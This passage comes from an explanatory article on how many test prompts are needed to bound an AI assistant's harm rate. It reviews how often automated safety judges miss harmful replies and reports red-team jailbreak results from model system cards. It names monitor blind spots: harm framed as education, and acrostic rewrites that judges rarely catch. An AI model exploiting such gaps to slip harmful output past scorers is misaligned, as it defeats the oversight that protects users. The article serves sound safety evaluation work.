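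The same calculation is impractical for ordinary traffic. If a is 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 19 million human labels. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find crashes involving pregnant women in police reports, warns that with a slightly imperfect scorer, the corrected count is already meaningless when about 1 case in 1,000 is positive.

When harm is rare, the better remedy is to count only the harms that people confirm. Here, reviewers would have to check about 82 false alarms among the 819,000 ordinary conversations. They may wrongly dismiss some real harms, so s has to describe the scorer and the reviewers together.

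#### How much do automated scorers miss?

A sensitivity of 90% is near the top of recent measurements. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), an automated judge missed 19 of the 240 replies that most human annotators considered unsafe, and flagged 12 of the 135 they considered safe. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but that is 26 missed harms as a share of all 270 replies, and the share of harmful replies missed is about 13%.

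Other scorers do much worse. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, of which 146 were harmful. The grader missed 76 of those and raised 233 false alarms. In 63 of the 76 misses, the harmful content was framed as education or explanation.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of customer-transaction agents in real use had a sensitivity of about 0.2, although the paper counted patterns of defects rather than individual replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on 35,508 replies to reworded Chinese queries. When a query asked the model to write an acrostic, the judges caught between 0.67% and 13.8% of the unsafe replies.

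The table applies these sensitivities to the misuse test, with a design effect of 1.9.

| Scorer | Harmful replies caught | Clean attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Robustness of Vision Language Models* | 92% | about 1,520 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 87% | about 1,620 |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 48% | about 2,920 |
| *Catching One in Five* | about 20% | about 7,000 |
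| *Who Judges the Judges?*, best judge on acrostics | 13.8% | about 10,100 |
| *Who Judges the Judges?*, worst judge on acrostics | 0.67% | about 209,000 |

The sensitivity in the formula, s, is the share of this model's harmful replies that the scorer catches. An average from another test can be far too high. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, the judges were weakest on the two acrostic techniques, which also produced the highest rates of unsafe replies across the tested models. Sensitivity also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The developer should therefore measure s separately for attacks and ordinary traffic.

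*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a measured s for another model assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Before a release, the developer often has to rely on this assumption, because a fairly safe new model produces too few harmful replies to measure s. The developer has to measure it on harmful replies from an older model or a deliberately less safe one.

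The scorer's measured sensitivity, s, also has sampling error. Suppose the scorer caught 90 of 100 known harmful replies. If the developer sets aside half of the misuse test's delta for this error, the exact lower limit on s is about 81%, and the misuse test needs about 2,050 attacks instead of 1,550. Even a scorer that caught 50 out of 50 could have a sensitivity as low as 94% at 95% confidence. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a Bayesian calculation that allows for this uncertainty instead of treating a scorer with no observed misses as perfect.

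### How the answer changes with the inputs

The corrected columns below use a scorer sensitivity of 90%, treated as known, and a design effect of 1.9 for attacks.

| Case | Attacks | Attacks, corrected | Ordinary conversations | Ordinary, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 736 | about 1,550 | 737,000 | 819,000 |
| Misuse is 1% of traffic | 7,376 | about 15,600 | 730,000 | 812,000 |
| Three harms in each test | about 1,750 | about 3,700 | 1.75 million | 1.95 million |
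| Tolerance of 1 in a million | 7,376 | about 15,600 | 7.4 million | 8.2 million |

The share of misuse greatly affects the number of attacks but barely affects ordinary traffic, so the plan should use the upper limit on that share.

Allowing up to three harms in each test requires about 2.4 times as many prompts as allowing none, but it makes a good model much more likely to pass. If prompts are independent, a model with a quarter of the permitted harm rate in each group would pass both tests only 16% of the time when no harms are allowed, compared with about 67% when up to three are allowed in each.

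The last correction is for shift between the red team's mix of attacks and that of real attackers. If the developer can assume that no kind of attack is more than three times as common among real attackers as in the red team's set, the misuse test needs three times as many prompts, or about 4,670. The developer needs to test traffic it can't replay, such as conversations with attachments, separately or state that the limit doesn't cover it.

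#### Severity and distance

If payments are capped at $1,000, as in the earlier example, the plan limits the expected loss to 1 cent per conversation, or $100,000 a month.

A lower cap on losses for one group of conversations can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the loss in an ordinary conversation can't exceed $50, and the developer tolerates an average loss of 1 cent per conversation, with no separate limit on the number of harms. If the developer allots half a cent of that to ordinary traffic, the harm rate there can be as high as 1 in 10,000. Bounding the rate at that level takes only about 37,000 clean prompts before the scorer correction.

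The general Wasserstein bound is too loose to be useful with the same 738,000 test prompts. If prompts were uniformly distributed over the ten-dimensional cube, the Wasserstein distance between the test prompts and the distribution they came from would be at least 0.118. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.02, this adds about 0.24 percentage points to the limit on the harm rate, which is more than 200 times the tolerance. The constant would have to be below 0.00009 to keep that term within the tolerance.

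### What developers report

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives a harmless response rate of 96.34% (± 0.16%) on single harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table doesn't give the number of prompts or define the margin. If replies are independent, the margin implies about 53,000 of them if it is a 95% interval, or about 14,000 if it is one standard error. Some requests may be translations of others, which would make the number of independent prompts smaller.

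In either case, the test is large enough for the misuse part of the plan, but the harm rate of 3.66% is about seven times the 0.5% limit. On the consumer service, with its system prompt, the rate is 1.46%, about three times the limit. These rates don't show that Claude Opus 5 would fail in the assistant's place, because the test leaves out the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production and its requests may be harder than those of real attackers.

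The same card reports a harmless rate of 100% on child-safety requests, without a margin of error. The table doesn't give the number of prompts either. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 1.5% for 200 prompts and 0.15% for 2,000.

External testers also looked for ways around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. One firm spent about 100 hours and completed one task, while another spent about 16 hours and completed none. These hours can't go into the formula, which requires the number of independent campaigns. A third firm's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task without success. If those attempts are independent, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt is 2.0% for each task. If each set of 150 is one adaptive campaign, the upper limit on the success rate per campaign is 95%, because there is only one failed campaign for each task.

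Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests, which implies an upper limit of 1.0% on the rate of unsafe responses. In ten runs of each of 61 harmful coding requests, the model refused 84.3% of the time. The 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points if all 610 runs are independent, but about 9 if runs of the same request always agree. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% and Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%, so comparing the three models depends on how independent the runs are.

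In the summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model's election results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error", without giving the margin. Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, without giving the number of attempts. The rest of the card may fill some of these gaps, but a reader of the summary can't tell a strong negative result from a weak one.

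None of these tests comes near 737,000 conversations drawn from ordinary use, and Anthropic does not present them as bounds on total harm in deployment. OpenAI's replay of 100,000 public conversations with each of three models is closer in scale. If a test of that size found no harm, and if the conversations were independent and the scoring perfect, it would show with the plan's 97.5% confidence that the harm rate is at most 3.7 in 100,000.

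### When the budget falls short

Suppose the developer can run only 10,000 ordinary conversations and 300 attacks, and neither test finds a harmful response. With the same scorer and design effect, the upper limits on the harm rate are 41 in 100,000 for ordinary traffic and 2.6% for misuse. Misuse adds at most 2.6 harmful conversations per 100,000, so the total limit is about 44 in 100,000, or 4,350 a month. If the assumptions hold, the developer can claim that limit with 95% confidence, but it can't claim that the assistant meets its tolerance of 100 a month.

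Ordinary traffic accounts for 94% of the limit, so any extra money should go to testing it rather than more attacks. The developer could also make a narrower claim, such as a limit for one type of attack, but only if the public statement is equally narrow.

Kaur proposes that developers publish the strongest claim their test supports, instead of reporting that they observed no harmful outputs. In her template, they state the threat behind each harm category, the unit that counts as one trial, the number of replies per prompt and the correlation between those replies. She recommends reporting two intervals for the bound, an exact one from the actual counts and one from a model of the dependence. If a harm is too rare for any feasible test, the developer should say so and name the other evidence behind the release.

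The required result should also be public before the test begins. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic's assessments of its catastrophic-risk categories still ultimately depend on judgement, and asks what higher score would have triggered its next biological threshold. That threshold concerns what a model can do rather than how often it causes harm, but the same objection applies to a harm test with no stated pass mark.

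### Adding observations after release

A developer with a limit of 44 in 100,000 can still release the assistant to fewer people. At 230,000 conversations a month, the expected number of harmful ones is at most 100. If the developer scores all of that traffic in the first month and finds no harm, the ordinary sample grows to about 240,000 conversations, and the red-team sample gains about 230 real attempts at misuse. The total limit then falls to about 2.8 in 100,000, so the developer can allow about 3.6 million conversations in the second month with the same maximum of 100 expected harmful ones.

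As long as no conversation has produced harm, the developer can recalculate each group's limit after every conversation without using more of delta. A limit can fall below the true harm rate only once the clean run is so long that its probability at that rate is below delta. Any longer clean run includes that one, so further checks add no chance of error. This argument fails after the first harm, and the developer then needs one of the bounds that hold no matter when testing stops.

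Monitoring also works when harm is fairly common. If the developer scores all 10 million conversations in a month and confirms 60 harms, the exact 95% upper limit is about 74 detected harms, or 83 after dividing by a detection sensitivity of 0.9. This puts the assistant's rate below the tolerance, assuming the cases are independent. But users have already received those harmful replies, so monitoring is a poor way to learn about a harm that is unacceptable even once.

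Real traffic reduces shift because it includes requests nobody predicted. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct for shift, though not for changes over time. Early users may differ from later ones, and attackers may not bother with a service until it is popular. The observations also describe only the version that produced them. If the developer retrains the model after a harm, the earlier clean replies count towards a bound for the new version only if the developer can show that its harm rate is no higher.

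An observation counts toward the sample only if someone records and scores it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors generated the 133 million exchanges under a setting that disabled the filters and the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the human side of the conversations. There were about 180 times as many exchanges as in the plan's ordinary sample, but they couldn't support any limit on the harm rate while they were unscored. Scoring the human side shows what the contractors asked for, but a harm rate also requires scoring the model's replies.
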